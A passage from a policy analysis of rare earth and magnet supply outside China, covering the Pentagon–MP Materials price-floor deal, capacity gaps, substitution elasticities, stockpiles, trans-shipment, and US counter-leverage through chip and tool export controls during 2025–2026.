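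- It lends $150 million for heavy rare earth separation. MP Materials is spending the loan on samarium and has until 2037 to repay it, at 5.38% interest.
- It guarantees a price of $110 a kilogram for the company's NdPr for ten years from October 2025.
- It commits to buying all the magnets from 10X for ten years, at the cost of making them, and guarantees the plant $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Project Blue's *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner to expand the US rare earth and magnet industry* adds that the guarantee rises by 2% a year.
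- If the Pentagon agrees, MP Materials can sell those magnets to other customers. The Pentagon then takes the first $30 million of earnings above the guarantee and half of anything beyond that.

In return, MP Materials has to build 10X, expand its heavy rare earth separation and enlarge the Fort Worth plant. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed to lend a further $1 billion for 10X.

The price floor works through a payment rather than a rule about what buyers must pay. MP Materials sells its NdPr at the market price, and the Pentagon makes up the difference:

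Payment = ($110 − benchmark price) × kilograms sold or stockpiled

When the companies announced the agreement, NdPr cost about $60 a kilogram. At that price, the Pentagon would owe $50 a kilogram, or about $304 million for a full year's output of 6,075 tonnes. If the price rose above $110, MP Materials would owe the Pentagon 30% of the excess. At $150, that would be $12 a kilogram, or about $73 million a year.

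The actual payments have fallen quickly. The Pentagon owed $51 million for the last quarter of 2025, according to Kitco's *MP Materials swings to Q4 profit on US government price support* (2026). It owed about $42 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $18 million for the second. For the last quarter of 2026, with NdPr selling at around $100 a kilogram, Corbett expects the Pentagon to owe about $8 a kilogram on 1,000 tonnes, or about $8 million.

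During a cutoff the price would probably rise far above the floor, so the Pentagon would pay nothing. The floor is most useful when a cutoff ends. Kannan and colleagues estimate that MP Materials has costs of $50 to $60 a kilogram, so without the floor it would lose money if China resumed exports and the price dropped to $50. A similar price collapse helped ruin Molycorp, the previous owner of MP's mine. The floor therefore weakens one of China's better tactics, restricting supply for a few months and then flooding the market.

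But the floor covers only NdPr, and for a robot programme outside China, dysprosium and terbium are scarcer. The floor also protects only one company. Wu asks whether the agreement will entrench a monopoly, and Kannan and colleagues think it could discourage new producers that have no guarantee of their own. James Litinsky, who runs MP Materials, is harsher about his competitors, saying in Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) that most of the projects now being promoted "simply will not work at virtually any price". His claim partly serves his company's commercial interest, but the industry's record gives it some support.

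The Pentagon would need more money to repeat the MP Materials deal for other minerals. It can pay for the deal from a fund for strengthening defence industries, but the law caps that fund at $750 million. Wu calculates that MP Materials alone would take at least 60% of that if NdPr were at $60 and 10X were operating.

### Who will buy the magnets

The United States also uses purchasing rules to create demand for non-Chinese magnets. Weapons makers already can't use magnets that were melted or produced in China. From 1 January 2027 the rule will also cover magnets whose rare earths were mined, refined or separated there, so a magnet made in Texas with Chinese dysprosium will no longer qualify. In July 2026 Trump signed an order that limits the Pentagon's power to grant waivers when a contractor can't find a domestic source.

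Weapons makers are good customers for a refinery that charges high prices. A Phoenix Tailings executive told the Associated Press that a $150 million weapons system may contain only $20,000 to $30,000 of critical minerals, around 0.02% of its price. Arnold Magnetic Technologies, a magnet maker in New York State, buys samarium from Solvay at well above the Chinese price and doesn't consider the cost a serious obstacle.

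But the deadline comes before most of the new supply. The same executive estimates that American defence needs 50 to 100 tons of samarium a year. Phoenix could make only about 200 kilograms in August 2026 and expects to reach 120 tons in 2027 or 2028. MP Materials plans to produce its first samarium in 2028. Contractors will have to rely on stocks, French samarium and any remaining waivers.

Outside defence, demand looks weaker. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States, but reports that the slow market is sending producers abroad. Litinsky, by contrast, says that MP Materials' 10X plant is fully contracted and that customers want more than it can make. Both may be right, because the government will take every magnet MP Materials can't sell, while most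 of its competitors have no such guarantee.

The market is slow partly because Americans buy many of their magnets inside finished goods. Kannan and colleagues estimate that Americans consumed over 16,000 tonnes of magnets in 2020, including those in imported products. A motor factory in Asia has little reason to order magnets from Texas. The truce with China probably reduces orders too, because a carmaker that can get Chinese magnets again may put off paying to test those from new suppliers. If so, calm periods help China keep its leverage, because new plants don't get the orders they need to gain experience.

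### How much is still missing

The IEA expects demand outside China to be 50% higher in 2035 than now, and existing plants to fall far short of it even after their planned expansions, especially in magnets. On top of those expansions, companies would have to double mining capacity outside China, quadruple refining capacity and increase magnet-making capacity sixfold to close the gaps completely.

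Entirely new projects would help, but too many of them are mines. If companies build everything they have announced, mines outside China could produce over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035, but refineries could produce under 40,000 tonnes, and metal and magnet plants could process only about 18,000 tonnes. Rare earths are about 30% of a magnet's weight, so 18,000 tonnes would make at most 60,000 tonnes of magnets. That would be enough for about 18 million robots a year if cars, wind turbines and weapons used none. The IEA's demand forecast assumes today's policies and no industrial explosion.

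Building enough plants to meet demand would cost about $60 billion over ten years, with nearly half going to refining and a third to magnets. The IEA estimates that a project's capital cost is 20% to more than 150% higher outside the dominant supplier country. Even so, the total is small for governments. It is slightly less than the $65 billion of public finance they had committed to critical minerals of all kinds by 2025, and less than the largest technology companies spend on data centres in a year.

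Private investors are less eager. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) reports that investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, even as prices recovered and China widened its controls. Unpredictable prices and politics seem to have put off more investors than high prices attracted.

### Where the time goes

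Price risk explains most of the delay before construction. Investors know that Chinese producers can undercut a new refinery, so they wait for a long-term contract, while customers want to see the refinery work before they sign one. A price floor or a guaranteed buyer solves this problem, and a government in an emergency could provide either within weeks. Grants don't solve it. The Pentagon helped pay for a cobalt mine in Idaho, but its owner, Jervois, suspended work there when the cobalt price fell.

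Permits probably matter more for refineries than for magnet plants. MP Materials began building its new magnet plant in Texas within four months of buying the site. Waste water was one of the problems that stopped the Lynas refinery in the same state. A government can waive its own rules, but a refinery still needs somewhere to put radioactive or salty waste.

Customer approval took about a fifth of the time between the start of work at Fort Worth and the first sales. Some of this testing is necessary, because a magnet that weakens when hot can ruin a motor. But carmakers also test slowly when they have another supplier. A robot maker with no magnets would presumably accept a new supplier in weeks or a few months, and tolerate more failures. Standardising magnets would also reduce testing, because there would be fewer designs to test. MP Materials is already trying to do this for drones through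 Project Swarm, which collects orders from several drone makers.

Equipment deliveries are harder to speed up. Some machines can take years to arrive from suppliers outside China, and grain boundary diffusion still depends on a single one of those suppliers. A government could pay that supplier to expand and order other machine builders to copy its designs. But those builders would have no experience making these machines, and several new magnet plants would be competing for the first ones.

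Money also can't buy experience quickly. MP Materials has run a separation plant since 2023 and still hasn't reached full output. Its magnet business employs just over 180 scientists, engineers and technicians, so it couldn't staff five new plants at once. Japanese engineers could help, and so could Chinese engineers willing to break their country's export rules.

If an emergency removed the price risk and most of the wait for permits and approval, a new magnet plant might take 18 months to two years to build and another six to twelve months to run well. Adding heavy rare earth circuits to an existing refinery might take a year. A new refinery would take perhaps three years instead of five. These are rough guesses that assume the builders can get the ore. New clay mines in Brazil or Malaysia could take longer than the plants they would supply, so dysprosium is likely to stay scarce after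 magnet-making capacity has caught up.

### The synthetic rubber programme

The United States has been in a similar position before. In early 1942 Japan conquered the parts of South-East Asia that supplied about 90% of American natural rubber. The country had less than a year's normal use in stock, and it needed tyres for tanks, aircraft and lorries. American factories increased their output of synthetic rubber from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 750,000 tons in 1944.

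The government achieved this by removing most of the ordinary causes of delay. It paid for about 50 plants and had private companies run them. The companies pooled their patents and agreed on one standard recipe for general-purpose rubber, so no plant had to develop its own. The government bought the output, so the companies faced no price risk. Customers had little choice about quality, and drivers put up with early synthetic tyres that wore badly and overheated under heavy loads. The government also rationed petrol nationwide, largely to save tyres.

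The US synthetic rubber program in World War II also accepted waste to gain speed. Butadiene, the main ingredient, was cheaper to make from oil, but the oil-based plants needed equipment that was also wanted for aviation fuel. Producers therefore made most of the butadiene for 1943 from grain alcohol, which cost much more. A country short of magnets today could similarly accept inefficient electrolysis cells.

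The American synthetic rubber programme of the Second World War is an encouraging precedent for timing. It took two to two and a half years to replace a material that the whole economy depended on, and rare earths would need much smaller plants. But in 1942 the United States had the world's largest oil and chemical industries and built nearly all the equipment itself. Its companies had also studied synthetic rubber for years and knew the German process. In magnets, the best equipment makers and most of the experienced engineers are in the rival country. The rubber programme's raw materials, oil and grain, were also plentiful at home, while dysprosium is not.

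### What would show the gap closing

MP Materials' output of dysprosium and terbium will be the most useful figure to track over the next year. Its goal is 200 tonnes a year, or about 50 tonnes a quarter, and Lynas has never made more than 26 tonnes in a quarter. If MP Materials reached that rate by the end of 2027 with ore from outside China and Myanmar, the two companies could supply enough of both metals for several million robots a year. If it made only 5 or 10 tonnes a quarter, the likely reason would be a shortage of ore, which would also limit new separation plants elsewhere.

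For magnets, sales to customers who have finished testing are a better measure of progress than announced capacity. If its plans hold, MP Materials should be selling magnets at a rate of at least 1,000 tonnes a year by late 2027 and starting up its 10X plant a year later. A second supplier of grain boundary diffusion equipment would help more than another mine, as would shorter delivery times for the furnaces and presses that every new magnet plant needs.

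Prices would help to confirm the trend. If the gap between European and Chinese dysprosium prices narrowed while China was still restricting export licences, the most likely cause would be supply from other countries, though weaker demand could have the same effect. If the gap narrowed only because China had started approving more exports, buyers outside China would be no less dependent on Chinese supply.

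## How far users can pay more, use less or buy through third countries

Until new refineries and magnet plants open, manufacturers without Chinese supplies have to manage with less. In 2025 some carmakers stopped production for lack of magnets, even though rare earths are a tiny part of a car's cost. The IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies that they make up about 0.05% of it, or $20 on a $40,000 car. Paying a hundred times as much for them would add only about $2,000.

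In the short run, paying more for dysprosium mostly determines who gets the remaining supply, because it can't increase that supply. How much other users lose depends on how easily they can do without dysprosium.

### Why a cheap input can stop a factory

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which shows how easily users replace one input with others when it becomes scarce. At zero they can't replace it at all. A standard production function with a constant elasticity gives the effect on output:

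Y = [s × X^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and X is the supply of the scarce input, each as a fraction of its normal level. The scarce input's normal share of costs is s, and the supply of every other input stays the same. Suppose s is 0.1% and the supply of the scarce input halves, so X is 0.5.

1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and X^ρ is 2. The bracket comes to 0.002 + 0.999 = 1.001, so Y is 1/1.001, and output falls by 0.1%.
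2. If σ is 0.1, ρ is −9 and X^ρ is 512. The bracket comes to 0.512 + 0.999 = 1.511. Raising this to the power −1/9 gives 0.955, so output falls by 4.5%.
3. As σ approaches zero, output falls in line with the scarcest input, so it falls by 50%.

A cutoff could remove much more than half of users' magnet supply. According to the IEA, existing magnet plants outside China and Myanmar meet only 14% of demand outside those two countries. The second column of losses shows what would happen if users had only that supply.

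| Elasticity | Output lost if supply halves | Output lost if supply falls to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 86% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, losing half the supply is almost harmless, but losing nearly all of it is serious. So a country that can find even a third or a half of its normal supply is far better off than one that can find only a seventh.

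A single car plant probably has an elasticity close to zero, because with half the steering motors it needs, it can finish only half its cars. The elasticity of a whole economy is higher, because a rising price moves material from users who can manage without it to users who can't. A loudspeaker company goes back to ferrite magnets, a carmaker sells more models with magnet-free motors, and the magnet plant uses the neodymium and dysprosium for other customers. This takes time, because magnets already cut for loudspeakers won't fit other products, such as robot joints.

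The formula also treats adaptation as smooth, when it usually comes in steps. A robot maker may have no alternative to dysprosium for nine months and then finish a new motor that needs none, after which the shortage hardly matters to it. A constant elasticity is therefore a rough guide to the damage over several months, and it probably overstates the damage from a cutoff lasting years.

### Two estimates of the damage

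The best-known estimate of the cost of a rare earth cutoff is the IEA's $6.5 trillion a year. The IEA started with demand outside China for rare earth magnets in 24 kinds of product, from cars and smartphones to missiles. It divided that demand by the amount of magnet in each product to get the number of products, then multiplied by their prices to get the revenue that would be exposed if China refused licences. Cars account for almost half of the total, which is equivalent to almost 10% of GDP outside China.

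This figure roughly corresponds to zero elasticity and zero supply, so, like the IEA's graphite figure, it isn't a forecast of lost income. It isn't an upper limit either, because the IEA thinks a long disruption could cost several times as much once services that depend on these goods, such as cloud computing and freight, are included.

The estimated loss depends far more on the assumed elasticity than on the exact size of the $6.5 trillion figure. If half the material were unavailable, and the formula applied equally to all these goods, their makers would lose about $6.5 billion of sales a year at an elasticity of 0.5, about $290 billion at 0.1, and more than $3 trillion at zero.

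*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, a US Geological Survey study by Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), models how American GDP would change if China exported neither metal for a year. It first estimates from past data that a 1% rise in price reduces demand for gallium by about 0.53% and for germanium by about 0.245%. For an input that makes up a tiny share of costs, these figures are close to the elasticity of substitution.

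Next, they allowed for stocks and spare capacity outside China and calculated how much metal would be left. The rest of the world would have 39.5% less gallium, at more than 2.5 times the old price, but only 5.5% less germanium, at a price 26% higher. They then used a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to work out which mix of output would stay closest to normal with the remaining metal.

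In this model the United States loses $3.4 billion of GDP (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). Gallium accounts for $3.1 billion, or 0.013% of GDP, nearly half of it in the semiconductor industry. Higher prices cause only 6% of the gallium loss and 2% of the germanium loss. Nearly all the loss comes from goods that factories can't make, as it did for carmakers in 2025.

Events since then suggest that the model underestimated how much prices would rise. Between 2023 and 2025, China's exports of germanium metal fell by about 80% but did not stop, and the European price still nearly quadrupled. Growth in other demand accounts for part of the rise. Nassar and colleagues also assumed that owners of germanium stocks would release enough to replace 58% of China's net exports. Owners likely released less, since anyone who expects a worse shortage next year has good reason to wait. According to S&P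 Global, American manufacturers were already reporting "acute" shortages, particularly of germanium, in April 2025.

The model also leaves out foreign-made devices that Americans couldn't import because the manufacturers had run short of materials. It doesn't account for downstream industries switching technologies, for example from optical fibre to wireless links, which would reduce the loss.

The IEA estimates that a rare earth cutoff would put over $1.5 trillion in sales at risk in the United States alone, more than 400 times the GDP loss the Geological Survey estimates for gallium and germanium. Part of the difference is that magnets go into far more products than gallium does. The rest is that the IEA counts sales rather than GDP and assumes no adaptation, while the Survey assumes some.

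A newer version of the Geological Survey's work also covers rare earths. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) assessed 84 minerals, using more than 1,200 disruption scenarios according to the Department of the Interior. In the ranking given in Mining Connection's *DOI releases draft 2025 list of critical minerals*, samarium came first, terbium fourth and dysprosium fifth, the last two just ahead of gallium and germanium. The ranking is based on each loss multiplied by its probability, so it can't be compared directly with either of the other two estimates.

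### How Japan adapted after 2010

The 2010 dispute is the best-studied case of users losing access to Chinese rare earths. Japan's coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain on 7 September. Within a week, Chinese customs officials had informally stopped all rare earth exports to Japan, according to Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy*. Shipments resumed that autumn.

China was also restricting exports to every country. It had cut its worldwide export quota for 2010 by about 40%, and the quotas continued long after the dispute with Japan ended. Rare earth prices rose as much as tenfold, according to the IEA. The price of dysprosium rose far more and peaked in August 2011, so the quotas and panic buying probably did more to raise it than the brief embargo did.

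Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, show how companies' adjustments kept the cost to Japan down. Some users found ways to use less material. Oil refineries temporarily changed their catalysts and magnet makers changed their alloys, according to Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think*. Human Progress is a pro-market advocacy group, but its examples fit Gholz and Hughes' findings.

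Larger changes took years. The Japanese government paid for programmes to redesign the motors in vehicles, industrial equipment and disk drives, and Japan's total rare earth demand is now nearly 30% below its 2010 level, the IEA reports. Better design explains part of the fall. But Japan also lost most of its share of world magnet production over roughly the same period, so some of the demand may have moved to China, where the rare earths go into magnets and motors that Japan then imports. The fall also took some 15 years, so it is poor evidence of what users could do in six months.

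*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, by Alfaro, Fadinger and co-authors, describes innovation outside China, but that response also took place over years, while China was still selling to the market.

### Why adapting was harder in 2025

In 2010 China mainly restricted raw materials, and Japan had a large magnet industry with engineers who could change an alloy when one ingredient ran short. The 2025 rules also cover finished magnets. Most of the companies that ran short, such as carmakers, bought their magnets or motors from others and so couldn't change the alloy themselves.

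Users have also made many of the easy savings already. In 2025 China put dysprosium and terbium under export licence, and these are harder to do without than the light rare earths it left out. Catalysts and glass polish, which have fairly good alternatives, contain mostly those light rare earths. Demand has shifted towards uses where rare earths are harder to replace. Electric cars took under 1% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2015 and take 9% now.

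Smuggling has probably become harder. Human Progress blames the failure of the 2010 embargo partly on thousands of small miners whom the Chinese government couldn't police, and on leaks through neighbouring countries. Since then China has given its mining quotas to two state-owned groups. In 2025 it began requiring companies to log all flows of rare earth products in a central database, according to the IEA.

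Buyers are in some ways better placed than in 2010, when Lynas had not yet opened its mine or its Malaysian refinery and Mountain Pass was closed. The switch to holmium suggests that the elasticity for dysprosium alone is well above zero, though it is lower for the heavy rare earths as a group.

### Motors that need fewer rare earths

Designers have several ways to avoid or reduce rare earths, and each has a penalty.

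| Option | What it saves | Penalty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrite magnets | All rare earths | Motor about 30% heavier, and usually larger | Mass production |
| Magnet-free motors | All rare earths | Use power and heat up while holding a position | In many electric cars |
| Higher gearing | Part of the magnet | Needs precision gears | In Western humanoids |
| NdFeB with little or no heavy rare earth | Dysprosium and terbium | Some loss of performance | Pilot to commercial |
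| Holmium or gadolinium | Dysprosium and terbium | China can restrict both | In use since 2025 |
| Samarium-cobalt magnets | Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium | Costly, and samarium needs a licence | Commercial |
| Iron nitride magnets | All rare earths | Heat resistance and durability unproven | First large plant under construction |

Ferrite looks like the most useful alternative magnet for robots. It stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as NdFeB, but designers can use more of it and reshape the motor, so the motor's total weight increases by much less than tenfold. Alden thinks ferrite motors could probably work in most of a humanoid's joints. They are least suitable for hands, where there is little room. Extra weight in an arm or leg also adds to the load on the other motors.

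Magnet-free motors suit robots less well than cars. A robot's shoulder may have to hold a box still for a minute, and a motor with permanent magnets needs less power to do this than one that has to keep creating its own magnetic field. Robot makers would benefit mainly if more carmakers switched to magnet-free motors, which would leave more dysprosium for robots. About a third of the battery-electric cars sold in 2025 already had no NdFeB motor, by Alden's figures, so carmakers know how to build them. But China makes most of the world's electric cars and would keep the dysprosium saved on those.

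Wind turbine makers can also choose designs that need less rare earth. According to the IEA, the manufacturer Vestas says its geared turbines use as little as a tenth of the amount in turbines whose generators turn directly with the blades.

A magnet that matched NdFeB without rare earths would change users' position completely. The leading candidate is iron nitride, which in theory could store about as much energy as an ordinary NdFeB magnet. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory in Minnesota that is planned to make about 1,500 tonnes of iron nitride magnets a year, less than 3% of the 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets that China exported in 2025. The IEA still places the technology between the laboratory and pilot production, and warns that the material can lose nitrogen. Companies can already buy large amounts of two rare-earth-free magnets, ferrite and an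 older alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt, but both are much weaker than NdFeB.

Robot makers may adapt faster than carmakers. A car company keeps the same motor for years and has to test any replacement for safety and durability. Humanoid designs still change often, and most of the factories in a large buildout would be new, so robot makers' engineers could plan for ferrite magnets from the start. They would be wise to prepare a ferrite design before a shortage, because redesigning dozens of joints during one would take months.

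### Stocks and rationing

Stocks are the simplest way to gain those months. The IEA estimates that countries outside China would initially spend a little over $2.5 billion to stockpile a year's imports of magnet rare earths from their main supplier, including oxide, metal, alloy and finished magnets. Holding this stock would cost about $200 million a year. For 11 high-risk minerals together, the IEA estimates that stockpiling would have a net cost of under $900 million a year.

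The form of the stock matters more than its price. Metals are the cheapest to keep, at about $3 million a year, and any magnet maker can use them, but a country without magnet plants would need an ally to process them. Finished magnets cost $180 million a year to keep and are ready to install, though only in the motors they were made for. If a robot maker changes its design every year, last year's magnets may no longer fit. Companies could sensibly keep a few months of magnets while governments store dysprosium and terbium.

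These heavy rare earths take up little space. At Alden's midpoint estimate, a million robots need 57 tonnes of dysprosium, which would fill less than seven cubic metres as solid metal. Buying the dysprosium is harder than storing it, because a government has to buy it before the cutoff, mostly from Chinese refiners, and China's licensing officials could refuse orders that look too large for the buyer's current production.

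Japan, South Korea and the United States already stockpile some critical minerals. The American stockpile had germanium but no gallium, according to a 2023 report cited by the United Nations University. In early 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion public-private plan to buy and store minerals for civilian industry, according to Industrial Info's *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026). The $12 billion is several times what the IEA's rare earth stockpile would cost to buy, but the plan covers many other minerals.

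If rationing halved consumption, a year's stock would last two years, about as long as an emergency magnet plant might take to build. A government could also reserve magnets for the uses it considers most important. The IEA's figures imply that an AI data centre contains about 8.5 tonnes of rare earth magnets. A hundred data centres would need 850 tonnes, or 1.5% of China's magnet exports in 2025, so they could probably still be supplied even if many makers of consumer goods were not.

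Discarded cars, turbines and electronics in Europe and North America also hold a large stock of magnets, but recovering them is slow because recyclers have to find the magnets, remove them and often separate the rare earths again. Disk drives from data centres are among the easier sources, because a few companies own large numbers of identical ones.

### Buying through third countries

Buyers can get around an export ban aimed at one country by importing through others. After China banned exports of antimony to the United States in December 2024, American buyers turned to Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much of it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the two countries had shipped about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide to the United States in five months, more than in nearly all of the previous three years. Much of the antimony probably came from China. American imports of gallium,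 which the ban also covered, rose too.

Companies can legally avoid a rule on magnets by importing them inside finished parts. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that carmakers were considering sending American-made motors to China to have magnets fitted, because China's licensing rule covered magnets but not finished motors. This would keep a car plant open, but it would move more of the work to China and would stop working once China restricted motors too.

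Rare earths are easier to smuggle before they are made into magnets. The dysprosium for a million robots would fit in three lorries, but the magnets would weigh about 3,250 tonnes and fill more than 150. A country with its own magnet plants and enough neodymium could therefore make many magnets with a small amount of smuggled dysprosium, while a country that has to import finished magnets would find the trade much harder to hide.

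China's end-user declarations give it more control over resale than it had in 2010, as the caution of yttrium exporters in 2026 suggests. If China cut off all foreign buyers, third countries would have little to resell beyond their stocks and what was smuggled out of China. But a total cutoff would turn many neutral countries against China, so a partial one is more likely, and trade through third countries can relieve a partial cutoff more effectively.

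### Measuring the elasticity

Economists can make a rough estimate of the short-run elasticity from any shortage by comparing how far use fell with how far the price rose:

σ ≈ ln(old quantity / new quantity) / ln(new price / old price)

Yttrium provides the most recent test. Japan's imports of yttrium oxide fell by about 70% in the first nine months of 2026, and by November the price in Europe was about 125 times the Chinese price. If the Chinese price is a fair guide to what foreign buyers used to pay, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln(3.33)/ln(125), or about 0.25. But imports aren't the same as use. If Japanese companies ran down their stocks and used only 35% less yttrium, σ is about 0.09. For an input that makes up 0.1% of costs, losing half the supply would reduce output by 0.2% if σ is 0.25 and by about 7% if it is 0.09. A monthly survey of how much yttrium Japanese coating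 companies hold and use would narrow this range considerably.

For magnets, the stoppages of spring 2025 are the obvious case to study, but they barely show up in annual trade figures. China exported almost as many magnets that year as the year before, so buyers recovered most of the lost shipments within months. A better study would use carmakers' internal records of how many magnets each plant expected in April, May and June, how many arrived, and how many cars it finished. If a plant received 60% of the magnets it expected and still built 95% of its planned cars without using stocks, its elasticity of substitution would be about 0.07, compared with zero if it built only 60% of them.

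A robot maker could learn more from an experiment than from carmakers' records. It could build a few hundred humanoids with ferrite motors in the arms and legs, then compare their work and battery life with those of its usual model. The time it took to redesign the joints would be a fair estimate of how long a dysprosium cutoff could delay production. If the ferrite robots were ready in six months and did 90% as much work, China could gain little by withholding dysprosium for years. If they overheated or couldn't lift enough, the company would depend on stocks and smuggled metal until new refineries opened.

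## What the United States and its allies can withhold in return

China will prefer bargaining to a long cutoff only if its rivals can offer or withhold something it values more than slowing them down. The United States and its allies control things China needs, mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. But they already withhold the best of these, so they have less left to threaten China with than their technical lead suggests.

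### What China still needs from abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got round the restrictions partly by renting chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

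In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in American export rules. The limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

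Chinese firms also rely on foreign factories to make chips they have designed. After the November rule, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC told Chinese customers that they would hold back some advanced chips until Washington approved them, according to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung's Chinese customers include Baidu's chip business and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody has confirmed how many chips this affects. Some phone chips now need licences too. One industry source expects Washington to grant them but thinks the wait could seriously disrupt production, much as delays in China's magnet licensing disrupted carmakers in 2025.

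China is replacing foreign AI chips with its own, but it still makes relatively few. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026, but Nvidia was already selling millions of faster ones.

Huawei's output depends on chipmaking tools, which are probably the allies' strongest leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more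 realistic. China still buys ASML's older machines and needs parts and servicing for them. It has made more progress in etching and cleaning equipment, and Reuters reported that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the tools for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

Japan could withhold photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers spread on wafers before printing a pattern. Japanese companies make about 90% of the world's supply. Photoresist spoils within months, so a chip plant can't stockpile several years' worth of it the way a government can stockpile dysprosium.

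Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip-design software in 2025. Chinese alternatives cover much of the work for older chips but less of it for the newest. A ban on sales to China would take effect gradually, because designers could keep using the software they had until their licences expired or they needed an update for a new manufacturing process.

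COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, needs foreign engines for its C919 airliner. They come from a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, and a Chinese replacement was still in flight tests in 2025. An engine ban would be useful for bargaining because it would hurt a project the Chinese government cares about. But it would do almost nothing to delay China in the industrial race, since COMAC delivered only 13 C919s in 2024 and a shortage of airliners wouldn't slow a robot programme.

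China doesn't produce enough ore of its own. The campaign group Global Witness put China's imports of rare earths from Myanmar at about 42,000 tonnes in 2023, more than twice China's quota for mining its own clays. Washington doesn't control this ore. A rebel force, the Kachin Independence Army, captured the main mining area in late 2024, and shipments fell. Yet in July 2025 Reuters reported that China was threatening to stop buying from the rebels unless they gave up an attack on a strategic town. The rebels had almost no refinery outside China to sell to, so they were in a poor position to threaten China. MP Materials stopped sending American concentrate to China in 2025, but that concentrate contained mostly light rare earths, which China has in abundance.

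America's largest unused threat may be financial. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) estimates that almost all of China's economic power over other countries comes from manufacturing, while financial services are an important source of America's. The American-led coalition controls more than 80 or 90% of many countries' international financial services. The United States has sanctioned small Chinese banks but never one of the largest, probably because cutting one off would also disrupt payments for U.S. imports.

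### The moves of 2025 and 2026

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%; requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Raises tariffs to 125%; requires licences for seven rare earths; bars dual-use exports to 16 American entities |
| 12 May 2025 | Cuts tariffs to 30% | Cuts tariffs to 10% |
| Late May 2025 | Restricts exports of chip design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane | Is still slow to approve magnet exports |
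| June and July 2025 | Lifts those restrictions; says it will allow H20 sales | Approves more magnet exports |
| 29 September 2025 | Extends export controls to subsidiaries of listed companies | |
| 9 and 10 October 2025 | Threatens a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software | Announces its broadest mineral controls |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Agrees to suspend the subsidiaries rule and cut tariffs | Agrees to suspend the October controls |
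| December 2025 | Says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip | |
| June 2026 | | Puts MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its control list |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspensions by two months | Extends its suspensions by two months |
| 16 November 2026 | Announces the rule on remote access to AI chips | Threatens countermeasures the next day |
| 24 November 2026 | | Extends its pause on the gallium and germanium ban |

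The best test of American counter-leverage came between May and July 2025. Washington complained that China was approving rare earth exports too slowly after the May tariff deal, and responded by restricting exports China needed, including software and engines. After negotiators met in London in June, China's commerce ministry said that it would approve qualifying export applications and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions in response. China's magnet exports more than doubled in June from their May low, and by early July Washington had lifted its restrictions on software and engines.

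This was a trade, but it doesn't show whose threat was stronger. China may have given way to get software and engines back, or it may have planned to resume magnet exports anyway and given up little by doing so a few weeks sooner.

The two governments described the Busan agreement differently. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would in effect remove the controls it had imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry promised only to suspend the October measures, and the older licensing rules are still in force.

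*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) describes most of the measures the two sides kept on hold in November 2026. The measures on minerals come from China's own notices.

| Side | What it has on hold | Until |
|---|---|---|
| China | A 24% additional tariff on American goods (another 10% still applies) | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Special port fees on American-linked ships | 10 January |
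| China | The export ban on 16 American entities and restrictions on 11 others | 10 January |
| China | The October 2025 mineral and battery controls | 10 January |
| China | The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 January |
| United States | The subsidiaries rule | 10 January |
| United States | Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | 9 January |
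| United States | Tariffs on Chinese goods covered by 178 exclusions | 10 January |

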